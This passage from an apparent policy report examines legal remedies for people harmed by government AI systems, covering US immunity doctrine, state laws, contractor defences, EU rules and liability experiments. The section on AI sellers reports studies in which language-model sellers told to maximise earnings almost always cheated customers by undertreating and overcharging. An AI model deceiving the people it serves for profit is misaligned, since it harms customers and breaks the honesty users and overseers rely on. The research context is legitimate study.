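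A court can still order federal agencies to stop breaking the law, as the judge in Oregon did. But whoever asks for such an order must show that the conduct is likely to harm them again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that they would choke him again. Someone scanned once in the street has the same difficulty. Even governments can fail at this stage. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued over immigration agents' conduct in the city, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists "biometric scanning" among the policies it calls unlawful. According to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026), the judge ruled that they had sued too late and had not shown the kind of injury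 needed to sue. They have until 1 February to try again.

### State laws against federal agents

Several states have tried to create the right to sue that Congress has not created. Illinois acted first in the current wave with its Bivens Act, which the governor signed on 9 December 2025. The act lets any person sue anyone who "knowingly engages in conduct" that violates the US or Illinois constitution while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* lists the remedies as damages, punitive damages, court orders and lawyers' fees. Juries may count it against an officer if he covered his face or drove a car without Illinois plates.

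The Act may not cover an officer who honestly relies on a bad match. If "knowingly" means only that the officer knew he was making an arrest, an unconstitutional arrest based on a wrong match would be covered. If it means he knew the arrest was unlawful, his trust in the app might protect him. On either reading, the vendor probably can't be sued under the Act, since an engineer who trains a matching model is not conducting immigration enforcement.

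The federal government sued Illinois thirteen days after the Act was signed. It argues that a state may not regulate federal officers or single them out, and the Justice Department adds that the law endangers officers who already face harassment. In August 2026 Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss the suit, deciding only that the federal claims were plausible enough to proceed. He has not struck the Act down, though Law & Crime's *Trump-appointed judge denies state's attempt to rein in ICE* presented the ruling as a significant defeat for the state. The federal government must file its main motion by 14 December 2026, and the last brief is due in March 2027.

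Dugan wrote that law enforcement cannot do its job while weighing "the effects of conflicting state law". The federal complaint also says the Act would deter officers. Both sides of the case therefore assume that the prospect of being sued changes what federal agents do, though neither has had to prove it.

Other states have gone ahead without waiting for the outcome. The Daily Record's *No Kings Act, allowing suits against federal officials, signed into MD law* (2026) reported Maryland's law in May, and Bloomberg Government's *New York Clears the Way for Lawsuits Against ICE* (2026) reported New York's at the start of June. In September, California became the fifth state to pass such a law in 2026 when its governor signed a No Kings Act. These laws cover more than 70 million Americans, according to Allen (2026) in *Protect Democracy applauds Governor Newsom's signing of the No Kings Act*.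 Bradley (2026) reports in *3 Californians amend immigration lawsuits after 'No Kings Act' signed into law* that three Californians amended their lawsuits to use the new law within days of the signing. Stark (2026), in *State Created Damages Remedies Against Federal Officials*, lists California, Maine, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states whose long-standing statutes also appear, as written, to allow damages against federal officials.

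A lawsuit by Juan Sebastián Carvajal-Muñoz, a Colombian civil engineer with a work visa, tests an older state law, the Maine Civil Rights Act. He says that immigration agents in Maine smashed his car window, dragged him out and drove him to another state, then let him go that evening when they realised they had no reason to hold him. He is suing the agents under both the Act and *Bivens*. His lawyer told The Marshall Project that if neither works, people in his position have no remedy at all. That is slightly overstated because the FTCA remains, but it doesn't make the agents personally liable.

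These laws are also constrained by a 1988 federal statute that bars people from suing federal employees under ordinary state injury law and sends such claims to the FTCA instead. The statute makes an exception for violations of the US Constitution, so the state laws could allow suits over those violations. The exception would not obviously cover a claim that rests only on a state constitution.

If the laws survive, people in some states will have a new right to sue, while the same agencies keep using the same app under the same president. Comparing states could then separate the effect of legal recourse from the effect of federal politics. The test would still be rough, because the defendants are individual officers, who do not choose the matching models. The first effect to look for would be officers checking a match before acting on it, and better models would come later, if at all.

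### Visas and deportation

US judges generally will not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa, even when the applicant says it rests on a mistake. There is a narrow exception when the refusal burdens a US citizen's own constitutional rights, but even then the government need only give a reason that is legitimate on its face. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), a consular officer had refused a visa to a citizen's husband, believing he belonged to a gang, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that his wife had no constitutional right to have him admitted. If software had produced the suspicion, no judge would have examined the software's error rate.

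Inside the country, immigration statutes bar courts from reviewing many discretionary decisions, including decisions to start deportation proceedings. In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Supreme Court held that lower courts also cannot order the government to change how it runs certain parts of the detention and removal system for a whole class of people, so each person has to win separately. Separate cases can settle disputes about one person's facts, but they are poorly suited to correcting a fault in a scoring model, which may affect thousands of people who each see only their own case.

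### Prisoners

State prisoners can sue guards and officials under Section 1983, the federal statute on constitutional violations by state and local officials. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 makes it hard for them to use this right. Fenster and Schlanger (2021) set out the Act's terms and argue for its repeal in *Slamming the Courthouse Door*.

Before suing, a prisoner must complete every stage of the prison's own grievance process, and some states allow only two or three days to file. Courts have thrown out cases because a grievance was in the wrong colour of ink. One man lost his case because he sent handwritten copies of his earlier appeals instead of photocopies, without telling officials that the photocopier was broken. Poor people outside prison can have court fees waived, but a prisoner has to pay the fee, which was $350 when Fenster and Schlanger wrote. Prisoners usually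 pay in instalments from a prison wage that averages between $0.14 and $0.63 an hour. At 14 cents an hour, earning the fee takes 2,500 hours. After three cases that a judge finds frivolous, malicious or legally inadequate, a prisoner generally has to pay the whole fee in advance.

Many courts read the Act to deny damages for mental or emotional harm unless the prisoner also suffered a physical injury. This matters for AI because a wrong risk score mostly causes harm that isn't physical. It can lead officials to move someone to a harsher unit or take away his visits. One prisoner, Roy Randall Harper, said that officials had classified him as an escape risk and moved him to housing where he could not keep clean or sleep. The court treated his damages claim as frivolous because the Act barred compensation for emotional suffering. Another prisoner, Aaron Isby-Israel, spent more than eleven years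 in solitary confinement and could not recover damages even though the court called the harm "obvious".

The Act also limits the fees that the losing side pays the prisoner's lawyer to a below-market hourly rate and no more than 150% of the damages. If a prisoner proves that a classification system was unlawful but wins only $1, his lawyer can recover at most $1.50, far less than the cost of an expert who can examine a scoring model. In 2020, only 7.6% of prisoners' civil rights cases had a lawyer, compared with about 90% of civil cases that did not involve prisoners. Court orders are also weaker, because a prison can ask a judge to end one after two years even if the prison has not complied.

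These limits apply only to people held for crimes. Appeals courts have held that immigration detainees are not "prisoners" under the Act. Relatives whose calls a prison monitors are not prisoners either, so a wife wrongly flagged by the monitoring system could sue without first filing a grievance.

### Welfare claimants

Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American welfare agencies have had to offer a hearing before cutting off benefits a family depends on. A claimant can also sue state officials in federal court. Amar and Mazzone (2025), in *The Illinois Bivens Act*, distinguish two kinds of suit. Under Section 1983, a claimant can seek damages from an official personally. In an *Ex parte Young* (1908) suit, the claimant asks a judge to order an official to obey federal law from now on, but cannot recover money for past violations.

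An official sued for damages can claim qualified immunity, which protects anyone who did not violate a clearly established right. Few courts have ruled on fraud-scoring software, so few rights in this area are clearly established. The state is immune from damages in federal court. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had paid benefits to elderly, blind and disabled people late, and the Supreme Court held that a federal judge could order the state to pay on time in future but could not make it pay what it already owed. A state that runs a faulty system therefore pays almost nothing in federal court for errors made before a judge steps in. State courts can be more generous, and Michigan's highest court has allowed damages over that state's unemployment fraud system.

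A hearing is also a poor way to find a fault in software. It can restore one family's food stamps without anyone asking why the system denied them, and the hearing officer doesn't have to tell the vendor about the error.

### Vendors and other contractors

Private companies do not share the government's immunity just because they work for it, but they can raise the contractor defence. Its oldest version comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River on the government's orders, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out a valid order.

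*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) was a product case about a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. Under the test as the Supreme Court restated it in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), federal law protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. The protection generally does not cover a stock product, or a defect that the specifications did not address. A vendor that sells an agency its standard face-matching model would therefore have more trouble claiming this protection than one that builds a custom targeting system to military specifications.

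The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knows about and the government does not. This encourages a supplier to pass on bad test results, but only if it ran the tests.

Two rulings in 2026 narrowed what contractors can claim. One was *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February. GEO runs a private detention centre in Colorado for ICE. Alejandro Menocal, who was detained there in 2014, sued on behalf of everyone held there. He objected to a rule that detainees clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and to a programme that paid $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that ICE had authorised both policies. The trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt them.

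GEO wanted to appeal that decision at once, which it could do only if *Yearsley* gave it immunity from being sued. The Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* provides only a defence to liability. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the protection applies only when a contractor acted lawfully within a valid authorisation, whereas an immunity shields a defendant even if it broke the law. A contractor that loses the argument before trial must wait until after the trial to appeal.

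The justices did not decide whether GEO's policies were legal, and a company that can show it followed valid orders will still win. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation* notes that they also left open whether contractors can claim qualified immunity. But the timing matters in practice, because GEO's failed appeal delayed the suit, now twelve years old, by more than three years. Without that delay, a vendor is more likely to have to hand over its internal records while they can still help anyone trying to fix the system.

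*Hencely v. Fluor*, decided on 22 April, arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base. The Army had approved his employment knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But its investigation put most of the blame on Fluor, which had let him check out tools he did not need and leave his work site without the escort that base rules required. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when the bomb went off. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

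The lower courts dismissed the suit on the theory that, in wartime, federal law displaces all state injury claims against contractors who work under military command. The Supreme Court rejected that theory by six votes to three. The FTCA's combat exception protects the military's own decisions, and Hencely was suing over conduct the military had neither ordered nor authorised. The majority used an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include the safety features state law requires.

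The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose an army's contract requires a vendor to test a target-recognition model on images of civilian vehicles, and the vendor skips the tests. After *Hencely*, a lawsuit would not be barred just because the failure happened in combat. If instead the army chose a low threshold for flagging targets and the model performed as specified, the vendor would probably not be liable, because the army made that decision. Victims therefore benefit more than before from contracts that spell out testing duties, but a contract that specifies an unsafe design in detail can still protect the vendor.

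The ruling revives Hencely's case, but he has not won it yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing. The dissenting justices warned that such trials would put military judgements and sensitive documents before the courts, and the government may withhold evidence it considers secret. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported within a week of the decision that contractors were poised to reconsider risk and pricing. This is some evidence that vendors notice a change in liability, though a company could charge more without taking more care.

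### Victims abroad

Those rulings exposed contractors to lawsuits, but *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, decided on 23 June, protected exporters. The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has persecuted. They say that Cisco, an American technology company, built surveillance systems that helped the authorities identify and arrest them, and that torture followed. Batt (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that the alleged systems included video surveillance with facial recognition. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which brings cases against technology companies.

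The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for violations of international law. The statute does not itself create any right to sue, but in 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges might create such rights in rare cases. *Cisco* ends that possibility. Six justices applied the rule from *Egbert* and found that the risk to foreign relations will always be at least one sound reason to leave the matter to Congress. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held that this law covers those who subject someone to torture, but not those who merely help.

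The Court never decided whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege. It left in place three old categories of claim, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, but none would help someone singled out by a surveillance system. Although the majority said it had never created a right to sue under the 1789 statute, a footnote in its opinion acknowledges that many plaintiffs obtained large settlements, some of several million dollars. Companies did expect to pay victims something, and now they can expect to pay less. Batt thinks the loss of the claim against executives may matter more, because the people who sign off on contracts had faced personal liability.

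The Court reached opposite results in *Hencely* and *Cisco* for a similar reason. No statute barred Hencely's suit, so the Court would not create a defence for Fluor, and no statute authorised the suit against Cisco, so the Court would not create a right to sue. Hencely could also rely on the ordinary negligence law of an American state. Foreign victims may now try suing under ordinary tort law too. Batt mentions Chiquita, a banana company that a Florida jury found liable in 2024, under Colombian law, for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives.

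People harmed abroad could also sue at home, but a local court may lack power over an American company, and the evidence is usually in the United States. In 2025 a Kenyan court agreed to hear a case against Meta over claims that Facebook's algorithms had spread incitement to violence during the war in neighbouring Ethiopia. Users of a foreign chatbot have one advantage over the Falun Gong plaintiffs, which is a contract with the vendor. But the vendor wrote that contract, and it often limits damages and specifies where users may sue.

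### European rules

European Union (EU) law gives victims stronger claims, at least on paper. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, and any injured individual can claim, whether or not they bought the product. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

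The main limitation of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive is the types of harm it covers, which are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A person who loses benefits because of a false positive therefore cannot claim compensation under it, and a person held overnight because of a false match can claim only if the experience made them ill. A related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

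Data protection law fills some of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that breaks its rules. Those rules require accurate personal data and restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same argument could help someone flagged by a welfare agency's fraud score. A separate directive gives a similar right to compensation for unlawful data use by police and prison authorities. The victim still has to show that somebody broke the rules, and a wrong match does not always prove that.

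The EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think it has been broken complain to a national market surveillance authority, so a charity could complain on behalf of an immigrant who is afraid to. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the person who complains to damages. People significantly affected by a decision can also ask the operator to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in it. The high-risk category includes many systems used in welfare, policing and migration.

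Several exceptions in the EU AI Act affect the people with the least recourse. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Authorities register high-risk migration and police systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, which makes it harder for people to know what to complain about. AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases that enter service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as welfare and migration from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Until those duties apply, a complaint that an agency failed to test such a system has little legal basis.

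Europe treats visas differently from the United States. Anyone refused a short-stay Schengen visa has a right to appeal, and the Court of Justice has ruled that the appeal must eventually reach a court. Some European courts have been as restrictive as American ones on claims arising from war. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians, and relatives sued Germany. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that German law on official liability did not apply to military operations abroad.

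| Setting | United States: possible claims | United States: main obstacles | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration enforcement | Damages from the government; damages from officers under some state laws; court orders | Immunity for policy choices, probably including how much to test; hardly any review of visa refusals | Compensation for unlawful data use; visa appeals; AI Act complaints |
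| Welfare | A hearing; orders to obey the law; sometimes damages from officials | State immunity for past errors in federal court; qualified immunity | Compensation for unlawful data use; AI Act complaints and explanations |
| Prisons | Damages from state officials; court orders | Grievances first; fees; limits on lawyers' pay and on damages without physical injury | Compensation for unlawful data use |
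| Foreign users | Claims against the vendor under contract, state or foreign law | Vendor's terms; distance; no new Alien Tort Statute claims | Product liability and data claims for users in the EU |
| War | Claims against contractors that departed from orders | Government immunity for combat and for harm abroad; secrecy | Military systems outside the AI Act; national law on damages varies |

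## Laboratory experiments: sellers with and without liability

Economists have tested the effects of liability in the laboratory, often in markets where sellers know more than their customers.

### Goods that customers cannot judge

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what he needed. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and car repairs are a standard example. A driver can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. A dishonest mechanic can do too little and leave the car broken (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or bill for work he never did (overcharging).

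An unexplained automated decision is similar in some ways. If a fraud model flags a welfare claimant, she cannot see how carefully anyone tested it or whether a better model would have cleared her. Unlike the driver, though, she may know the result is wrong, because she knows whether she committed fraud. The more important difference is that she is not a customer and can't take her claim to another agency. The economists' description better fits someone who asks a foreign company's chatbot for medical advice, or an agency that buys a face-matching model without testing it.

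### The experiment with 936 participants

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran the first large experiment on such markets, with 936 undergraduates. The students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, a customer was equally likely to need a minor or a major repair and did not know which. (The repairs are an illustration, since the students traded abstract "qualities".) Sellers posted a price for each repair. If a customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which repair the customer needed, and the customer had to accept whatever the seller did and charged. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6. A major repair fixed either problem, but a minor repair fixed only a minor one. A working fix was worth 10 points to the customer, and anyone who did not trade got 1.6 points. Four points were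 worth one euro.

Suppose a customer needs the major repair, which is priced at 8 points. If the seller is honest, he and the customer each make 2 points. If he does the minor repair and charges for the major one, he makes 6 and the customer loses 8. Cheating therefore earns the seller 4 extra points and leaves the customer 10 points worse off. In the care model, a seller interested only in money would stop cheating if he expected to pay more than 40% of that 10-point loss.

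Dulleck and colleagues varied four features of the market in every combination. Liability required a seller to fix the customer's problem, and verifiability required him to charge for the repair he actually did. When sellers could build a reputation, customers recognised those they had dealt with before but did not learn how other customers had fared. With competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller, instead of being assigned one by the computer.

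In the table, undertreatment is the share of customers needing the major repair who got the minor one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Market | Undertreatment, no liability or verifiability | Efficiency, no liability or verifiability | Undertreatment, verifiability only | Efficiency, verifiability only | Efficiency, liability only | Efficiency, liability and verifiability |
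|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 53% | 18% | 60% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 56% | 27% | 38% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 64% | 14% | 36% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference to efficiency, which was at least 71% in every market with liability and at most 46% in every market without it. Competition cut prices by about two points and drew in more customers. It did not raise efficiency when sellers faced neither liability nor verifiability, because they cheated the extra customers too. In that setting, reputation on its own increased trade and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment.

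Verifiability worked less well than liability, although theory predicted that it would work equally well. The reasoning was that customers should prefer a seller who earns the same margin on both repairs, because he has no reason to do the wrong one. But few sellers set prices that way. The most popular prices were 6 and 8, which gave a seller 4 points on a minor repair and 2 on a major one. A notice telling a claimant that software scored her is a little like verifiability, because she learns what the agency did but not whether it was right. If the comparison holds, such notices will do little by themselves.

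These results are weaker evidence about deterrence than they seem. The computer prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone, so no seller weighed the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of a repair. Dulleck and colleagues measured the value of a remedy that never fails, and real courts are much less reliable. Their sellers also knew exactly what each customer needed, whereas an agency has to spend money to find out where its model goes wrong.

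In the experiment's market without liability or any of the other three features, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, while about as many always did the minor one and charged the high price. How a customer fared therefore depended largely on which seller he got. In the simplest markets without liability, 57% of customers traded again in the round after a satisfactory repair, compared with 32% after an undertreatment. Even so, undertreatment showed no clear downward trend in those markets.

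Customers also missed much of the cheating, because a customer with a minor problem never found out that the seller would have cheated them on a major one. Dulleck and colleagues point out that reputation had much larger effects in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always detected bad quality. This fits the idea that a feedback channel depends on people being able to see the harm.

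### Paying to protect somebody else

In experiments on care, the person harmed may have bought nothing. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, gave students in Jena, Germany, 40 points each and paired them with others who held 30 or 50. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the other person's points. The student with 40 points could pay 1 point to cut that chance to 1%. This prevented an expected loss of 1.2 or 2 points, so the pair gained on average.

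| Rule | Predicted share of decisions to pay, if people care only about money | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the theory predicts, mainly because people took so much care without it. Most of the increase came from the more selfish participants. Angelova and colleagues asked the students to rate their own selfishness from 0 to 6. Without liability, students were about 16 percentage points less likely to pay for safety for each additional point of selfishness. With liability, the ratings made no clear difference.

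Officials would probably treat people who cannot sue worse than the 50% figure suggests. Participants made their choices before learning whether they would be the person who could cause the accident or the one who could lose everything, which may have made them more considerate, whereas an official who approves a deportation app does not expect to be deported. The potential victims were also fellow students, which may have had the same effect.

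Angelova and colleagues found that participants who could not fully compensate the victim took as much care as those who could. This is consistent with the theory, because even the poorer participants could pay at least 70% of the harm, and under strict liability paying for safety made sense for anyone who would bear more than 50%. The result doesn't show how an agency that expects to pay 4% would behave. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, studied pairs of firms that caused harm together and might be too poor to pay their shares, and found that insolvency led to underinvestment. A small vendor and its customer could be in a similar position.

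Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, found much less goodwill. They put 196 participants into groups of four. In each round, a participant could take a harmless action worth 6 points or a harmful one that was worth more but reduced the other three members' scores by 4 points each. The value of the harmful action varied by chance. When it was 14 or 16 points, the participant gained 8 or 10 more than from the harmless action, but the others lost 12 in total, so the group lost overall.

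| Liability for harm | Chose harm when it gained them 8 | Chose harm when it gained them 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% |
| Strict, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% |
| Strict, always enforced | 9.5% | 18% |

Half the participants in Jena took care without liability, but hardly anyone did in this experiment. The most likely reason is that people had to give up more. The Jena students gave up 1 point out of 40 for safety, whereas avoiding harm here meant giving up more than half of the 14 or 16 points available. The benefit to others per point given up was about the same. Another possible reason is that everyone in these groups could harm everyone else, so people may have expected others to harm them. If the size of the sacrifice explains the difference, goodwill may be enough to secure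 cheap precautions for people who cannot sue, but not an independent audit or a human check of every match.

The results for half-enforced liability matter most for people who have some recourse but seldom succeed in using it. Many participants refrained from harm even though they expected to pay only 6 points in damages for a gain of 8 or 10, a trade that a selfish person would always have made. Deffains and colleagues estimate that participants with no law counted each point of uncompensated harm to others as a loss of 0.28 points to themselves, and that participants under strict liability counted it as 0.5. At the 0.5 weight, someone under half enforcement who gained 8 from harm expected to keep 2 points after damages and leave the others 6 points worse off, which counted as a loss of 3 to him, so he was better off refraining. Someone who gained 10 expected to keep 4, so he went ahead.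 This matches the table, where a minority chose harm for a gain of 8 and a majority for a gain of 10.

A law seems able to change behaviour by marking something as a wrong that deserves compensation, even when the expected damages are too small to deter anyone. Angelova and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. In the second half of their experiment, participants took more care when the victim had more to lose, but only without liability. This is one comparison in half of the data, and the evidence from Deffains and colleagues is stronger.

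Participants in the liability game could also send each other disapproval points, and later small fines, after each round. People who had caused harm were somewhat less likely to do so again after receiving them. But without liability, nearly everyone still chose to cause harm, even though those responsible were criticized in every round.

Strict liability also had a drawback, because it deterred some participants from actions that benefited the group. In some rounds, the harmful action gained the participant 14 points and took 12 from the others, so the group gained overall. With full enforcement, 94% took the action under negligence but only 83% under strict liability, even though it was still profitable for them.

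### AI systems as sellers

The sellers so far were people, and many were honest although they had no financial reason to be. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, replaced them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in a one-round version of the repair game with competition. Erlei told the model to maximise the earnings of the person it sold for. Without liability, it always did the minor repair and charged for the major one. In the same game, about 30% of human sellers tried to cheat at least one of their four customers.

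Human customers seem to have expected this. Without liability, 66% of them traded when the seller was human and 44% when it was an AI. Total income was 61% of the maximum possible with human sellers and 37% with AI sellers. With liability, it was 84% with both. These income figures include what people earned by not trading, so they are not comparable with those in the 936-person experiment.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When customers could see the goals, sellers whose AI maximised the joint earnings of seller and customer won business from those who chose selfish goals, and the markets became very efficient without any liability. When the goals were hidden, the improvement disappeared. Showing customers the goals worked here because they could choose between sellers.

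In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both sellers and customers. In 16-round markets with competition but without liability, reputation or verifiability, sellers with no stated goal intended to undertreat 99.8% of the customers who needed a major repair, compared with 73% for students in the 2011 experiment. When the prompt said that sellers cared only about fairness, the AI sellers' rate fell to 1.7%. The AI customers did not punish sellers for undertreating, because they mostly looked at prices and kept buying once these were low enough.

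One sentence in the prompt therefore made the difference between almost universal cheating and almost none. Whoever runs such a system writes that sentence, and liability is meant to give them a reason to write a fair one. Neither AI experiment tests whether liability has that effect. The researchers wrote the prompts in one, and liability in both was a rule that the models had to obey, with no damages to pay. The experiments also have limited likeness to the systems in this report. An AI agent that handles benefit claims under instructions to save money would be a closer parallel than a face-matching app, which does not decide to cheat anybody.

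### From participants to agencies

Because the researchers set the rules themselves, politics, haste and secrecy cannot explain why people took more care under liability. This is good evidence that liability can change how individuals behave when little money is at stake, but much weaker evidence about organisations. In the care experiments, the person who chose how careful to be also paid the damages. The official who approves an app in a federal agency usually does not pay them, so liability might affect behaviour less there than it did in Jena.

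No participant was under political pressure either. A student in Jena who skipped the precaution saved about 17 cents, while an official who delays an app for six months of testing may have to answer to politicians who want more arrests.

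## Natural experiments: what changed when the right to sue was removed or restored

People's ability to sue hospitals, prisons, aircraft makers and oil companies, or to make them pay, has changed over time or differed from case to case. None of these cases involves AI, but they involve real organisations rather than students playing experimental games for small sums. American military medicine is the closest match to the question, because some patients could sue over bad care and others in the same building could not.

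### Troops who could not sue their doctors

Under the *Feres* rule, active-duty troops could not sue over negligent treatment by military doctors in military hospitals. Their spouses and children, as well as retired personnel, could sue over treatment in the same hospitals. All of these patients, including active-duty troops, could sue over care that the military bought from a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to estimate how care changes when the patient has no right to sue. The study used records on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It concentrated on hospital stays, where the risk of a lawsuit is greater than in outpatient care.

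Frakes and Gruber measured how much less care troops received on base than off it, then subtracted the same gap for patients who could sue in both places. Comparing troops only with their relatives would mislead because troops tend to be healthier, and comparing troops on base only with troops off base would mislead because military hospitals might treat everyone differently. In one version of the analysis, which includes patients of all ages, treatment on base was about 5% less intensive than off base for people who could always sue and about 9% less intensive for troops. The difference of about four percentage points is the estimated effect of immunity.

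Patients partly choose their hospital, though, and troops with complicated illnesses might prefer civilian ones. Fifteen military hospitals closed during the period, most of them under a national programme of base closures that probably had little to do with how their doctors treated patients. A closure made people nearby 23% less likely to have their hospital stay in any military hospital, so some troops switched from a hospital where they could not sue to one where they could. After a closure, treatment of troops became 3 to 4% more intensive relative to that of neighbours who could sue all along. That increase is surprisingly large, given that only about 13 in every 100 troops needing a hospital stay switched. Other versions of the estimate range from about 2% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

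Frakes and Gruber's main estimate is that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%. The biggest change was in diagnosis, where patients who could not sue received 22% less testing, such as X-rays and heart scans. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital.

As the theory predicted, doctors spent less on patients who could not sue. But the theory also predicts that those patients will suffer more harm. On the harm curve used earlier for the face-matching system, 22% less care would mean 28% more harm, and no such increase appeared here. Many of the extra tests probably protected doctors from lawsuits without doing much for patients. This is good evidence against the simple prediction that less recourse means more harm, because it comes from a large group of real patients and a legal rule that no hospital chose.

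This evidence does not rule out a small amount of harm. Across all hospital stays in the data, the chance of dying within 90 days was about 0.5%, and the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days was 4%. If immunity had raised deaths by a tenth, that would mean roughly one more death per 2,100 stays, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of patients being slightly sicker. Missed diagnoses can also take years to cause death, and the longer-term death rate covers only one year.

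The study also bears on Levinson's objection that damages do not influence governments the way they influence firms. Doctors in military hospitals pay none of the damages when a soldier's wife wins a claim over her treatment, yet they still seem to have ordered more care for patients who could sue. They may have wanted to avoid an investigation and a damaged reputation, as Jacob and Shapira's theory suggests. An official who approves a face-matching app has less reason to worry about this because, unlike a patient who knows which doctor treated her, a person wrongly arrested seldom knows who decided how much to test the software.

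### More surgery without liability

Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found the opposite effect in childbirth, where immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment, again with no measurable harm to patients. Caesareans rose by about 4% in data on just over a million births, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*.

Jonathan Gruber's explanation is that fear of lawsuits makes doctors intervene less when the danger is making a mistake by intervening. He adds that doctors are in effect paid more for caesareans, so liability might usefully deter unnecessary ones. The point about pay probably applies better to civilian hospitals, because the doctors who operated more were military doctors immune from lawsuits, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary.

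A false accusation of fraud resembles an unnecessary operation more than a missed test, because the agency acts against someone it should have left alone. If agencies behave like the obstetricians, immunity should lead them to flag more people, as the agency did in the threshold example when it bore only 4% of the victim's cost.

### Why troops may have been safer than other people who cannot sue

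Doctors had reasons other than the threat of lawsuits to look after troops. Medicine has strong professional norms about what a patient is owed, and a doctor who ignores them may lose the respect of colleagues. Doctors also meet their patients and often see when a treatment fails. An engineer who trains a face-matching model may never hear about the people it misidentifies, and her profession has no settled standard for how much testing she owes them. The military also wants its troops back at work, so it loses something when its hospitals make mistakes, while ICE loses much less when it detains the wrong person for a night.

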